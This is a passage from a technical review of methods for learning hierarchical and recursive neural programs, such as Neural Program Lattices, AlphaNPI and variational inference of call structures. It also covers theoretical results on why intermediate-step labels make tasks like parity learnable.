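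With more levels, the calculation would have to include the whole stack, and the number of combinations would again grow exponentially. Fox and colleagues therefore train the lowest level first. They use it to infer which procedures produced the actions, rewrite the flat traces as sequences of calls to those procedures, and train the next level on the rewritten traces. While they train one level, a temporary LSTM stands in for the levels above. As a result, the sum is no longer exact for the whole program, and an error at a low level can affect the levels above it. The method's procedures also cannot call themselves or take arguments.

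PHP did much better than NPL on NanoCraft:

| Full traces, out of 64 | NPL | PHP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 50.2% | 96.9% |
| 64 | 72.4% | 100% |

The second row is the more informative comparison because every trace is full. Neither method has hidden calls to infer, so PHP's advantage there cannot come from better inference. Fox and colleagues attribute at least part of it to the simpler model, but they also used a different batch size and a version of the task without colours or materials.

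After training on 160 addition traces, only three of them full, PHP was correct on all test sums of 500 and 1,000 digits. With fewer than ten full traces, Fox and colleagues had to stop training the main program early, and they tried several saved versions of the model to find one that worked. They also made sure that the training data contained every possible column of digits at least once.

The step count can again make it hard for a model to handle inputs longer than those it was trained on. In a loop, ADD's count grows with the number of columns, so the network that decides when to return may learn to depend on the counts it saw in training. Fox and colleagues therefore tried models with and without the count as an input to that decision at each level.

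Flat traces improved PHP only when the full traces alone already gave decent results. Otherwise, they could lead training to a different hierarchy from the intended one, and Fox and colleagues had to use fewer flat traces or give them less weight. This is to be expected, because the method weights structures by their current probability, and a few full traces may not make the intended structure sufficiently more probable than the others. Fox and colleagues left open whether the alternative hierarchies might work equally well.

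### Inferring the calls with a second network

*Imitation Learning of Hierarchical Programs via Variational Inference* (Fox, Shin and colleagues, 2018) trains all levels together by adding an inference network, which takes the whole demonstration as input and outputs a possible call structure. The procedures then train on that structure as if it came from a full trace. The inference network can use later actions as evidence. In the demonstration W L C R, for instance, it can use L, C and R to decide whether W belongs to a subprogram, whereas the procedures must choose W before the other actions happen.

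If $x$ is the demonstration, $z$ a call structure, $P$ the probability under the procedures and $q$ the probability under the inference network, training maximises the right-hand side of

$$\log P(x) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\left[\log P(z, x) - \log q(z \mid x)\right]$$

The expectation is an average over structures that the inference network proposes, so training can estimate it from samples. The two sides are equal when the network proposes each structure with exactly the probability that the procedures imply. The method excludes any structure that would produce actions different from those in the demonstration.

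The 2018 version still used some full traces. One test involved Karel, a teaching language for programs that move a robot around a grid. The learner received eight full traces and up to 56 flat ones:

| Karel program | 8 full traces only | With 8 flat traces | With 24 flat traces | With 56 flat traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 93% | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| B | 81% | 75% | 89% | 89% |
| C | 88% | 90% | 91% | 94% |

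The flat traces helped overall, although a small number made program B worse. In another task, Fox and colleagues had to train on full traces alone before adding flat ones, because the flat traces otherwise obscured the signal from the full ones.

Fox, Shin and colleagues (2019), in *Hierarchical Variational Imitation Learning of Control Programs*, then trained models without any full traces. On bubble sort with lists of up to ten numbers, a model with six procedures in four levels reproduced 76% of the test traces exactly after 30 demonstrations. An LSTM needed more than 70 demonstrations to do as well. The 76% is still well below the perfect test scores that Cai and colleagues' recursive NPI achieved with full traces.

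They also trained models on short Karel demonstrations and tested them only on longer ones. The new method generalised better than the LSTM on every program but one. It is unclear how much the subprograms contributed to this advantage, and the method's simpler memory may explain part of it. The comparison included models with 1, 6 and 31 procedures. In a separate test of data efficiency, the deepest hierarchy did best on one program and worst on another.

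Training also had to encourage the method to use its hierarchy, because every procedure could take any action and a single one could in principle do the whole bubble sort. Fox and colleagues added a term to the objective that encouraged the inference network to spread its choices, and gradually reduced the term's weight during training.

### What people still supply

| Method and task | Full traces | Structure chosen in advance |
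|---|---|---|
| NPL, addition | 10 of 160 | The set of programs and the maximum call depth |
| PHP, addition | 3 of 160 | The procedures, and the level of each |
| Variational method of 2018, Karel | 8 of up to 64 | One procedure for the main program and one for each loop or condition |
| Variational method of 2019, bubble sort and Karel | None | The number of procedures, and which can call which |

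The designers also chose the elementary actions, which partly determines which subprograms are worth learning. If "record a carry in the next column" were a single action, the trace W L C R would shrink to two actions, and CARRY would contain only one of them.

None of these experiments showed a system learning recursion from flat traces. Li and colleagues expected NPL to reduce the supervision needed for Cai and colleagues' recursive programs, but did not test this. The 2019 method allows self-calls in principle, but its experiments used procedures arranged in trees, where no procedure can call itself.

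For some demonstrations, simple rules can group the actions. Xing, Lin and Lieberman (2026), in *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?*, recorded actions in a slide editor and grouped them automatically, for instance by starting a new group when the user moved to another part of the screen. They included the demonstrations in the input to the language model Claude Sonnet 4. On 43 vaguely worded tasks, the model succeeded on 76.7% without a demonstration, 86.0% with a flat list of actions and 90.7% with named groups. The named groups added only two successful tasks over the flat list, so most of the benefit came from the actions themselves. On 42 precisely worded tasks, demonstrations made no significant difference in either format.

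All these methods still need demonstrations from a person or program that can already do the task. AlphaNPI, which Pierrot and colleagues trained on bubble sort, needs no demonstrations because it learns from reward.

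## Learning subprograms from reward

Checking a result is often easier than demonstrating how to reach it. People can see whether a list is in order even if they couldn't describe a sorting procedure. Reinforcement learning uses such a check in place of demonstrations. The system attempts a task, receives a reward if the result passes, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned the reward.

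The reward carries far less information than a trace. A full trace gives NPI's controller the correct output at every step, while the reward comes once, at the end, and doesn't show which step was wrong. Early in training there may be no rewards to learn from. For example, if a program consists of five calls in a fixed order and the controller picks each at random from six options, it succeeds about once in 7,776 attempts.

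Subprograms add another difficulty, because a program can make all the right calls and still fail when one of the subprograms makes an error. If it calls ten subprograms that each work 95% of the time, about 40% of the attempts in which it makes the right calls earn no reward.

### Trial and error without search

Xiao and colleagues trained parts of the Combinatory NPI, whose controller only has to run a few program templates, with a basic method called REINFORCE. The controller picks each slot at random according to its current probabilities. After the attempt, training changes the weights $\theta$ in proportion to

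$$R \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z_t \mid c_t)$$

where $z_t$ is the slot chosen at step $t$, $c_t$ the detector's bit and $R$ the reward. A positive reward makes every choice in the attempt more likely, including any useless ones, and a negative reward makes them all less likely. An attempt of $T$ steps earned $1 - 0.1T$ if it completed the task and $-1 - 0.1T$ if it did not, so only successes of fewer than ten steps earned a positive reward.

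The controller learned three of the four templates, all except tree recursion, and each had its own practice task. The linear recursion task was to copy an array number by number and then write "OK". An easier version ended after the first number. The table shows how many of 100 training runs learned all three templates.

| How training chose among the three tasks | Full tasks only | Easy and full tasks mixed | Easy task first, then the full one |
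|---|---|---|---|
| All equally often | 7% | 17% | 49% |
| Those with larger errors more often | 31% | 78% | 91% |

Sequences were the easiest template to learn, and linear recursion was the hardest. The controller rarely learned all three templates without help, even with only four slots to choose from.

Recursive NPI did much worse with the same help. With two versions of each practice task, it had six programs to learn and eight to choose from at each step. It completed the easy tasks in 25% of runs and the full tasks in none. With three versions, it failed even the easy tasks in every run. This supports Xiao and colleagues' argument for sharing templates, but it doesn't show that reward cannot train a recursive NPI, because they did not test one with a single version of each task.

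Once the controller could run the templates, Xiao and colleagues used reward to learn appliers, the one-line programs that fill in a template's slots. The first applier had to complete a procedure for finding the largest number in an array, and 79 of 100 runs succeeded. Unlike training on traces, reward left the choice of algorithm partly open, so some runs found a pass of bubble sort and others a pass of selection sort, which keeps a pointer on the largest number so far. Learning an applier for the whole sort then succeeded in 62 of 100 runs.

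### A test for every program

AlphaNPI, by Pierrot and colleagues, searches for a successful trace and then trains the network on it. The method comes from AlphaZero, which learned to play Go and other board games by using a network to guide its search and the search results to improve the network.

The user specifies each program by a name, a level, a pre-condition that must hold before it starts, and a post-condition that must hold when it ends. For BUBBLESORT, the post-condition is that the list is sorted. A program can call only programs at lower levels, or itself if the user has declared it recursive.

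| Level | Programs for bubble sort | Example of a pre-condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Move one pointer, SWAP, STOP | SWAP: the pointers are at different positions |
| 1 | COMPSWAP, RSHIFT, LSHIFT | RSHIFT: the pointers are not at the right-hand end |
| 2 | BUBBLE, RESET | BUBBLE: both pointers are at the left-hand end |
| 3 | BUBBLESORT | BUBBLESORT: both pointers are at the left-hand end |

The levels make each search much shorter. Pierrot and colleagues estimate that sorting $n$ numbers takes $5n^2$ elementary actions, but only $2n$ calls if BUBBLE and RESET are already available. For seven numbers, that is 14 calls instead of 245 actions.

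The network is close to the original NPI, but programs take no arguments, and returning is an ordinary action called STOP. A new output, $V$, predicts the reward that the current program will earn.

### Searching for a successful trace

Before each step, AlphaNPI tries out possible continuations in the environment and then restores the earlier state. In each trial, it moves through a tree of possible actions by repeatedly choosing

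$$a = \arg\max_{a'} \left[\, Q(e,a') + U(e,a') + L(i,a') \,\right]$$

where $e$ is the current observation and $i$ the running program. $Q$ estimates the reward after an action, based on earlier trials. $L$ favours programs at levels close to the caller's, so that BUBBLESORT tries BUBBLE before it tries moving single pointers. $U$ favours actions that the network considers likely but the search has rarely tried:

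$$U(e,a) = c\,P(e,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(e,b)}}{1 + N(e,a)}$$

Here $P$ is the network's probability for the action, $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $c$ is a constant set to 0.5. Suppose 15 of BUBBLE's 16 trials have started with COMPSWAP and one with RSHIFT. If $P$ is 0.7 for COMPSWAP and 0.3 for RSHIFT, then $U$ is about 0.09 and 0.30 respectively. If $Q$ is 0.1 for COMPSWAP and 0 for RSHIFT, and $L$ is equal because both programs are at level 1, the next trial starts with RSHIFT.

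When a trial reaches a state that the search has not yet evaluated, the network's prediction $V$ serves as its result. When a trial reaches STOP, its result is −1 if the post-condition fails and $0.97^n$ if it holds, where $n$ is the number of steps in the trace, so shorter programs score higher. $Q$ is an average of the results that gives more weight to the better ones. If two trials return 1 and −1, for example, $Q$ is 0.76 rather than 0. This weighting is reasonable because no opponent can block the better continuation.

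If the search selects a program that is not elementary, AlphaNPI starts a new tree for it, with the LSTM's state set to zero and that program's own post-condition as the reward. When the program ends, AlphaNPI tests the post-condition. If it holds, the caller's search resumes from its saved state and treats the whole call as a single step. If it fails, AlphaNPI discards the entire trace, including the caller's part, so a caller that made the right choices is not penalised for a subprogram's error. Pierrot and colleagues found that training was unstable without discarding these traces.

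After 200 trials, when learning to sort, AlphaNPI converts the number of times it tried each action into probabilities $\pi^{mcts}$ and draws the next action from them. The network then trains on the stored steps to minimise

$$\ell = \sum \left[\, -(\pi^{mcts})^{T} \log \pi + (V - r)^2 \,\right]$$

where $\pi$ holds the network's own probabilities and $r$ is the program's final reward. The first term moves the network's choices towards those of the search, and the second improves its predictions. Suppose the search gives two actions probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the network gives each 0.5 and predicts a reward of 0.4, and the program succeeds. The step then adds 0.69 + 0.36 = 1.05 to the loss. As in the original NPI, the network learns from examples of correct steps, but here the search produces them.

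Training starts with the level 1 programs. AlphaNPI adds the next level once the average reward of every current program exceeds 0.97, and it trains more often on those with lower rewards. Learning to sort took about two hours on a laptop.

### Sorting with and without search

Pierrot and colleagues trained a looping version on lists of two to seven numbers and a recursive version on lists of two to four. They tested both on 40 random lists of each length, first with a small search of five trials per step and then with the network alone.

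| Version | 10 numbers | 20 numbers | 60 numbers | 100 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loops, with search | 100% | 100% | 95% | 40% |
| Recursion, with search | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Loops, network alone | 85% | 85% | 40% | 10% |
| Recursion, network alone | 70% | 60% | 35% | 10% |

Pierrot and colleagues conclude that AlphaNPI matches NPI trained on full traces, but this is true only with search. Without search, AlphaNPI's recursive network failed on 30% of lists of ten numbers, while Cai and colleagues' recursive NPI sorted every test list using the network alone. Search also lets AlphaNPI try an action, undo it, and check the result against the post-condition before committing to it, which ordinary NPI cannot do.

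The environment also helps by giving the controller a bit that shows whether the list is sorted, so BUBBLESORT no longer has to count its sweeps, as it did in Reed and de Freitas's version. In the recursive version, each call works on only its own part of the list, so its trace is short and constant in length, which also makes the search easier.

The system does not discover recursion by itself either. On short lists, the search often finds solutions in which the program never calls itself, so Pierrot and colleagues deducted 0.9 from the reward for such solutions when a program was declared recursive.

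Another experiment removed the hierarchy and trained AlphaNPI to sort with elementary actions alone, on lists of up to four numbers. With search, it sorted 94% of lists of length 3, 42% of length 4, 10% of length 5 and 1% of length 6. This shows how much the hierarchy contributes, but removing BUBBLE and RESET took away both the shortcuts they provide and the separate tests that reward partial progress. Those rewards may matter more than the calls in making sorting learnable.

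### Tower of Hanoi with any number of disks

AlphaNPI succeeded most clearly on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pillars and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack from the source pillar to the target pillar, one disk at a time, without placing a disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks this takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves. The recursive solution moves all but the largest disk to the third pillar, moves the largest to the target, and then moves the others on top of it.

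The program can call itself, move a disk from source to target, stop, or swap the roles of two pillars. When it calls itself, the environment sets the largest disk aside and starts a new game with the pillars' current roles. When the call ends, the environment puts the disk back and restores the roles.

Pierrot and colleagues trained on two disks only. They tested one trained network with 2, 5, 10 and 12 disks, and it solved every test without search. Twelve disks take at least 4,095 moves.

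They also give a way to prove that a trained network works for any number of disks. It receives only five bits: whether each of three moves is possible, whether there is only one disk, and whether the puzzle is solved. For two disks, the proof requires the network to take these eight steps:

| Step | Source to auxiliary possible? | Auxiliary to target possible? | Source to target possible? | Solved? | Action |
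|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Swap auxiliary and target |
| 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Call itself |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No | Swap auxiliary and target |
| 4 | No | Yes | Yes | No | Move a disk |
| 5 | No | Yes | No | No | Swap source and auxiliary |
| 6 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Call itself |
| 7 | No | No | No | Yes | Swap source and auxiliary |
| 8 | No | No | No | Yes | Stop |

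With three disks, the network starts with the same observation as with two and the same hidden state of zero, so it takes the same first step. It then takes the same second step, which is to call itself on the two smaller disks. If that call succeeds, those disks sit on one pillar and allow the same moves as the single small disk did in the two-disk case. The network therefore receives the same third observation, and so on through all eight steps. The same argument extends the result from any number of disks to the next.

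The proof therefore only requires watching the network solve the puzzle with one disk and with two. As in Cai and colleagues' proofs, this is enough because of the state reset and the small number of observations. The proof does not cover every trained network, because some may solve two disks in a different way. *Differentiable Exact Learning* describes it as a guarantee for agents that meet conditions on the base case and the recursive trace.

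### What the tests replace

AlphaNPI needs no traces, but people must still supply the list of subprograms, their levels, a test for each, and an environment that can return to earlier states. Someone could write the test for BUBBLESORT without knowing any sorting procedure, but the test for BUBBLE makes sense only to someone who has already decided on bubble sort. The specification therefore contains much of the division into subprograms that a full trace would show, though not the order of the calls.

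The NeurIPS 2019 reviews published with the paper raise the same objection. One reviewer wrote that AlphaNPI had traded one kind of strong supervision for another. A second doubted that every useful subprogram can have a meaningful test, since some only set up later steps. Both still rated the work positively. The objection is right about how much people supply, but the trade can still be worthwhile, because a test works for inputs of every size and doesn't require a program that already solves the task.

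### Quicksort and errors one level down

AlphaNPI's programs take no arguments, which makes some algorithms awkward to express. De Toni, Erculiani and Passerini (2021) restored arguments in *Learning compositional programs with arguments and sampling*, so that one program could act on different pointers. They trained the new version and the original on a non-recursive quicksort with lists of two to seven numbers. The environment included a stack for saving pointer positions. The table gives the accuracy of three of the new version's programs, each tested on 50 random lists per length, and of the original's quicksort.

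| Length of list | Splitting a range | Next level up | Whole quicksort | Whole quicksort, original AlphaNPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| 10 | 98% | 96% | 66% | 0% |
| 20 | 100% | 90% | 42% | 0% |
| 40 | 100% | 98% | 22% | 0% |
| 60 | 98% | 94% | 2% | 0% |

Quicksort nearly always fails on long lists, even though each of its subprograms works almost every time. If it made 40 independent calls to a subprogram that works 94% of the time, all of them would succeed only about 8% of the time. A threshold such as AlphaNPI's 0.97 average reward is therefore too low for subprograms that other programs will call many times.

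De Toni and colleagues noticed that training gave little weight to a few difficult lists because they hardly affected the average. They stored the lists on which a program had failed and sometimes trained on them again, but the results above already include this retraining. They also tried a search that considers only a sample of the possible calls. It examined fewer possibilities for some programs, but the quicksort learned with it sorted only 6% of lists of length 5.

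### Moving blocks with a robot arm

In the tasks so far, the elementary actions always work. Pierrot, Perrin and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Compositional Neural Programs for Continuous Control*, removed this assumption with AlphaNPI-X, which controls a simulated robot arm and four coloured blocks. It learns in three stages:

1. **Basic skills.** One network learns to bring the blocks to given positions. It provides 20 elementary programs, such as placing block 1 on block 2, each of which runs for 50 small arm movements.
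2. **A model of the skills.** A second network learns to predict where everything will be after each skill has run.
3. **Programs.** AlphaNPI's search learns to combine the skills, using the model's predictions in place of the simulated robot.

The third stage needs no further arm movements, so the environment no longer has to return to earlier states during the search. The skills required about 700,000 practice episodes, and the model another 50,000.

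Skills that work from a fresh starting position may fail when they follow one another, since the previous skill can leave the blocks and the arm in an unfamiliar arrangement. In a second phase of training, half the episodes therefore began where an earlier one had ended. This greatly improved performance on sequences of skills. The final programs succeeded at these rates over 100 trials for each program:

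| Task | Network alone | One plan, made at the start | New plan after every skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move all blocks of one colour to their zone | 68% | 95% | 95% |
| Stack the blocks of one colour in their zone | 82% | 92% | 94% |
| Move every block to the zone of its colour | 2% | 54% | 63% |
| Stack each colour in its zone | 1% | 25% | 38% |
| Stack all four blocks | 2% | 19% | 31% |

Replanning after every skill helped on the longer tasks because the model's predictions drift from what happens. Two standard reinforcement learning methods scored zero on every task. They had to find whole sequences of arm movements without first learning the basic skills, so the comparison shows how hard the tasks are but doesn't isolate the benefit of subprograms that call other subprograms.

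AlphaNPI-X also chose at random which program to practise, instead of starting with the easiest. It still learned the simpler programs first and then used them in the harder ones. People had to supply the list of programs, their tests and their levels, a requirement that Pierrot and colleagues call "still quite strong".

### Learning a parser from finished trees

A learner can also work out what its subprograms should do without being given a name or a test for each. In *Towards Synthesizing Complex Programs from Input-Output Examples*, Chen, Liu and Song (2017) trained a network to parse programming languages, that is, to turn a line of code into a tree that shows its structure. They trained it only on code and finished trees.

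The network controls a hand-built machine with a call stack. Each entry on the stack, called a frame, has a function number and a short list of partial trees. SHIFT reads the next symbol into the top frame, REDUCE combines items there into a tree, CALL adds a frame, and RETURN moves the top frame's contents into the one below. FINAL ends the run. Parsing x + y takes nine instructions:

```
Instruction    Frames (top frame last)
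SHIFT          [x]
REDUCE         [Id]
SHIFT          [Id +]
CALL           [Id +] [ ]
SHIFT          [Id +] [y]
REDUCE         [Id +] [Id]
RETURN         [Id + Id]
REDUCE         [Sum]
FINAL          the tree for x + y
```

In x + y * z, the called function has to parse y * z before it returns, but in x * y + z it has to return after parsing y. The controller cannot check which operator came before, because its only inputs are the top frame's function number, the labels of the trees in that frame, and the next symbol. It can, however, keep track of the operator by using a different function number after each one. Chen and colleagues set how many function numbers were available, but the controller had to learn during training what each one meant.

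The reward was more informative than AlphaNPI's because it also measured how wrong an incorrect tree was. If $d$ is the number of edits needed to turn the output into the correct tree, the reward was

$$-\log(3d + 0.01)$$

which is about 4.6 for a correct tree, −1.1 for one edit and −2.7 for five.

Even so, ordinary reinforcement learning got stuck on solutions that fitted only some of the examples. Many traces produce the right tree for a single example, but most do not follow from rules that also work for the others. For x + y alone there are nine correct traces. In a toy language with only addition and multiplication, there are about 7.5 billion possible traces of the right length for an expression of seven symbols. Chen and colleagues therefore divided the learning into two phases:

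1. For each example, reinforcement learning looks for a few sequences of instruction types that can produce the correct tree. Ignoring the instructions' arguments at first reduces the 7.5 billion possibilities to 23,816. An inner loop then tries to find arguments that work. This usually leaves three to five candidates per example.
2. The system picks one candidate for every example and trains a controller on the whole selection. If the controller parses some examples wrongly, their current candidates become less likely in the next selection. A consistent set usually emerged within 30 attempts.

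The examples also arrived in order of length. With three candidates per example, there are about 282 billion ways to choose one candidate for each of 24 examples, but only 729 ways for a lesson of six new examples.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on two small programming languages, using 100 to 150 carefully chosen training examples that averaged fewer than ten symbols. The trained parsers were correct on every test input, including 1,000 programs in each language that averaged 5,000 symbols, about 500 times the training length. A network that generates trees directly reached 99.6% on one language after training on a million programs of about 50 symbols, but scored zero on programs of about 500. Without the ordered lessons, Chen and colleagues' method also scored zero on inputs longer than those in training.

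They regard recursion as the key to this result. A stack is useful for parsing nested code, but their controller also carries no hidden state between steps and can be in only a limited number of situations. These properties are enough for reliable behaviour on long inputs in systems without self-calls. The comparisons don't show how much each feature contributed, because they replaced the whole system at once. The machine was also designed specifically for parsing.

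### When the value of a call depends on the caller

In *Recursive Reinforcement Learning*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2022) model a task mathematically as a set of decision processes that can call each other and themselves, with no limit on stack depth. A process may have several exits, corresponding to different return values. The best choice inside a call can depend on the caller, because different callers may benefit from different exits.

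In general, no algorithm can decide whether any strategy has an expected reward above a given value, even if every strategy finishes in finite expected time. Hahn and colleagues' learning method replaces the stack with one number for each exit of the current process, the reward expected after leaving through that exit. They prove that, under mild assumptions, the method converges to the best strategy for finite processes that have a single exit or involve no chance.

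The single-exit case helps to explain why AlphaNPI can learn its programs separately. If a call can end in only one way, the choices made inside it don't change the expected reward afterwards, so the best choices don't depend on the caller. A post-condition has a similar effect because it rewards the same kind of ending for every caller, although two successful calls can still leave the environment in different states.

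### Longer programs from learned parts

Later systems use other ways to reduce what people have to specify. In *Hierarchical Programmatic Reinforcement Learning via Learning to Compose Programs* (2023), a controller learns from reward to join short programs into a longer one. It selects them from a space of programs a network has learned from a dataset, so nobody has to name each part or write a test for it. An earlier method searched the same kind of space for one complete program, and its scores dropped sharply on targets longer than 40 actions, the maximum in its dataset. The new method's advantage grew with target length in tests of up to 100 actions. However, its parts run one after another and do not call each other.

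*Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026) avoids reward altogether by replacing all-or-nothing choices with smooth approximations, so gradient descent can train the whole system from examples. A single network carries out a program one symbol at a time, and training determines what each symbol does. Researchers have also used reward to teach language models to delegate parts of a task, starting from models that already have many of the necessary skills.

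## Learning the division into modules without supervision

Neural Program Lattices still needed a few full traces, and AlphaNPI needed a list of subprograms with a test for each. A harder problem is to find reusable subprograms from input-output pairs or raw behaviour alone, with practical amounts of data and computation.

A network that must learn the division into modules without supervision faces three difficulties. Several divisions can fit the data equally well. Even if only one fits, finding it may take too long. And after learning a useful procedure, the network may learn a second copy for use elsewhere instead of reusing the first.

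Much of the research concerns modules, which are parts of a network that each do one job. Unlike a subprogram, a module may have no name, arguments or caller to return to. But in both cases the learner has to work out which jobs to separate.

### Ten bits out of a hundred

The parity problem shows how different the first two difficulties are. The input is a string of 100 random bits, and the answer says whether the number of 1s at ten particular positions is odd or even. The learner doesn't know which ten positions count, so the number of candidate sets is

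$$\binom{100}{10} \approx 1.7 \times 10^{13}$$

A few dozen examples are enough to identify the right set. A wrong set gives the right answer on a random string only half the time, so each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong sets. After 51 examples, the chance that any wrong set still fits is below 1%.

Finding the right set is much harder. A computer that checked a million sets per second would need 200 days to try them all. Gradient descent isn't an obvious shortcut, because it relies on small changes that each make the answers slightly better. A network that uses nine of the right positions and ignores the tenth does no better than guessing, since the tenth bit is as likely to reverse the answer as to leave it unchanged.

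Labels for partial results remove this obstacle. Suppose each example also lists the parity of the first relevant bit, of the first two, of the first three and so on. The first label always equals one of the 100 input bits. The second is the parity of the first label and one of the other 99 bits, and each later label adds one more bit. The learner now has to compare at most 100 + 99 + … + 91 = 955 candidates.

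Parity is not hard for every method. If $w_i$ is 1 when position $i$ counts and 0 when it doesn't, each example gives a linear equation:

$$w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_{100}x_{100} = y \pmod 2$$

Slightly more than 100 examples normally determine all the unknowns, and Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving linear equations, finds them in about a million elementary steps. The method works only if the answers contain no errors and someone has recognised that the problem is linear. Parity therefore shows that gradient descent can fail to find a rule even when the data determine it and another algorithm finds it easily.

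The examples determine the parity function but not how it is divided into parts. There are 34,459,425 ways to combine ten bits two at a time, and all of them give the same answer. The choice matters when another task needs one of the parts. If a new task needs the parity of positions 3 and 7, a learner that has never computed it separately has nothing to reuse.

### What labels for the steps make possible

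Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) proved in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* that such labels make parity learnable for a simple recurrent network. In their version, the parity depends on only half of the $d$ input bits. The labels form a tree, with the parities of pairs of relevant bits at the bottom, then those of groups of four, and so on up to the answer. The network outputs the labels one at a time. Like NPI, it is given the correct earlier steps during training but relies on its own when used. The chance of a wrong answer is at most the sum of the error rates of the individual steps, each measured with correct earlier labels.

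Apart from logarithmic factors, the theorem guarantees success after this many training steps:

$$\left(\frac{\phi + \log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon}\right)^2$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the target error rate, $\delta$ is the acceptable chance that training fails, and $\phi$ measures the complexity of the individual steps and grows exponentially with the number of symbols that each step depends on. With labels, each step depends on two symbols, however large $d$ is, but without them the answer depends on $d/2$ bits at once, so the guarantee becomes useless.

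The lack of a guarantee doesn't prove that training will fail. Wies and colleagues rely on an earlier theorem for that, which shows that gradient descent without labels needs exponentially many steps to do noticeably better than chance. The theorem covers only full gradient descent, which uses all the data at every step. Stochastic gradient descent, which uses a few examples at a time, can learn parity efficiently from specially constructed starting weights.

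The gap also appears in practice with ordinary starting weights. Wies and colleagues trained a transformer the size of the language model BERT-base. It learned the 32-bit task easily with labels, but without them it had made no progress after more than two million training steps.

They also extended the result to every function computable in polynomial time. Any such function has a circuit of simple logic gates, and labelling the output of every gate makes the function learnable. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some of these functions are impossible for any polynomial-time algorithm to learn from answers alone. But only someone who already has the circuit can label every gate, so these labels give much the same kind of help as NPI's traces. It remains an open question whether a small, fixed number of labels could bring a similar advantage.

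In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) proposed a measure of which tasks need such help. A task's globality is the smallest number of input symbols that one must consider together to predict the answer measurably better than chance, given how often each symbol occurs. The ten-bit parity task has a globality of 10, but with running parities as labels, each step has a globality of 2. They conjectured that an ordinary transformer, trained from random weights, can efficiently start to learn a task if and only if the task's globality stays constant as the input grows.

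They proved part of this for a graph task. In the basic version, the input lists the edges of either one ring of $2n$ vertices or two separate rings of $n$, and the model must say whether two given vertices are connected. Any $n-1$ edges look the same in both cases, so no small part of the input helps. A transformer with 10 million weights failed to learn the task for rings of seven or more vertices within 100,000 training steps. The proof covers a variant with one ring or three, and it assumes random starting weights and gradient descent with limited precision or added noise.

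The theorem also covers transformers that can write intermediate symbols before they answer. At least for this task, being able to write these symbols doesn't help a model learn if training doesn't supervise them, and it isn't enough for the model to discover which intermediate results to compute.

Once Abbe and colleagues trained the model to list the vertices along the path, it learned the task easily, but a model trained on paths of six steps failed on paths of twelve. When they let the model use only the question and the latest state to write the next state, it could follow longer paths. This restriction removes the history of earlier steps, much as NPI's state reset does at the start of a call. With the same restriction, models trained on parities of up to 30 bits could handle 50 to 55 bits, and models trained on addition generalised from 10 digits to 18 or from 4 to 26, depending on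 the input format.

### Enough data to identify a rule, but no way to find it

Finding a reusable subprogram is, in its simplest form, finding one rule that a learner can apply again and again. Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, studied this case. Their rule takes the text so far and adds one symbol. After $T$ steps, the last symbol is the answer. If the rule belongs to a finite set $F$, the number of examples needed is at most

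$$m \leq \frac{2}{\epsilon}\left(\log|F| + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

This holds even if the learner is given only questions and answers. The number of steps, $T$, doesn't appear in the formula, so the same number of examples is enough whether a rule is applied ten times or 1,000 times. If each step could follow a different rule, the number of examples would have to grow with $T$. For some other classes of rules, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to $T$ when the learner isn't given the steps, but at most with the logarithm of $T$ when it is.

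The difference in computation is greater. One simple kind of rule takes a weighted sum of the last $d$ bits and outputs 1 if the sum reaches a threshold. If the steps are visible, each one is an example of the rule, and linear programming can find suitable weights in polynomial time. If the steps are hidden, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn the task, assuming that a certain class of circuits is hard to learn. That assumption follows from standard cryptographic assumptions, such as the difficulty of breaking RSA encryption. A learner can therefore have enough data to identify a single repeated rule but no practical way to find it.

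Joshi and colleagues also constructed a class of rules that can simulate Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. With visible steps, learning takes polynomial time, and the number of examples needed depends mainly on the length of the program rather than its running time. Two later papers study how the number of examples depends on the number of steps. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) covers learning both with and without visible steps. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) covers learning with visible steps under a stricter measure, which counts the whole output as wrong if any symbol is wrong.

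These hardness results show that some tasks can't be learned without help, but they don't show how hard a particular task is. The Neural GPU learned binary multiplication from questions and answers alone, although few training runs succeeded. Labels for the intermediate steps can also come from other tasks instead of from someone who marks the steps. If a learner must solve the parities of two, three and four relevant bits as separate tasks, the answers contain the same information as the step labels. A varied set of tasks can thus make a hard task learnable, provided the learner reuses what it learned from the easier ones.

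### Two adders for the same sum

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, tested whether ordinary networks reuse what they learn. They trained a network, froze its weights, and then searched for the weights needed for one part of its task. To find them, they trained a mask that switches individual weights on or off, with a penalty for each weight left on.

In one experiment, the network received four numbers, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, and had to output $a + b$ and $c + d$, keeping only the last two digits of each sum. The two sums used different inputs and outputs, but a single adder could have computed both. The table gives the results for an LSTM that received one pair at a time, so it did not have to calculate both sums at once.

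| Weights left switched on | $a + b$ correct | $c + d$ correct |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% |
| Only those needed for $a + b$ | 100% | 1% |
| All except those needed for $a + b$ | 4% | 96% |
| Only those needed for $c + d$ | 1% | 100% |
| All except those needed for $c + d$ | 99% | 3% |

Guessing would be right 1% of the time. The network had learned two almost independent adders for the same function.

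A network that had to add or multiply the same two numbers, using the same inputs and outputs for both operations, separated the two functions. They shared many weights near the input and output but fewer in between. Weight sharing depended more on where the data entered and left the network than on whether the calculations were the same.

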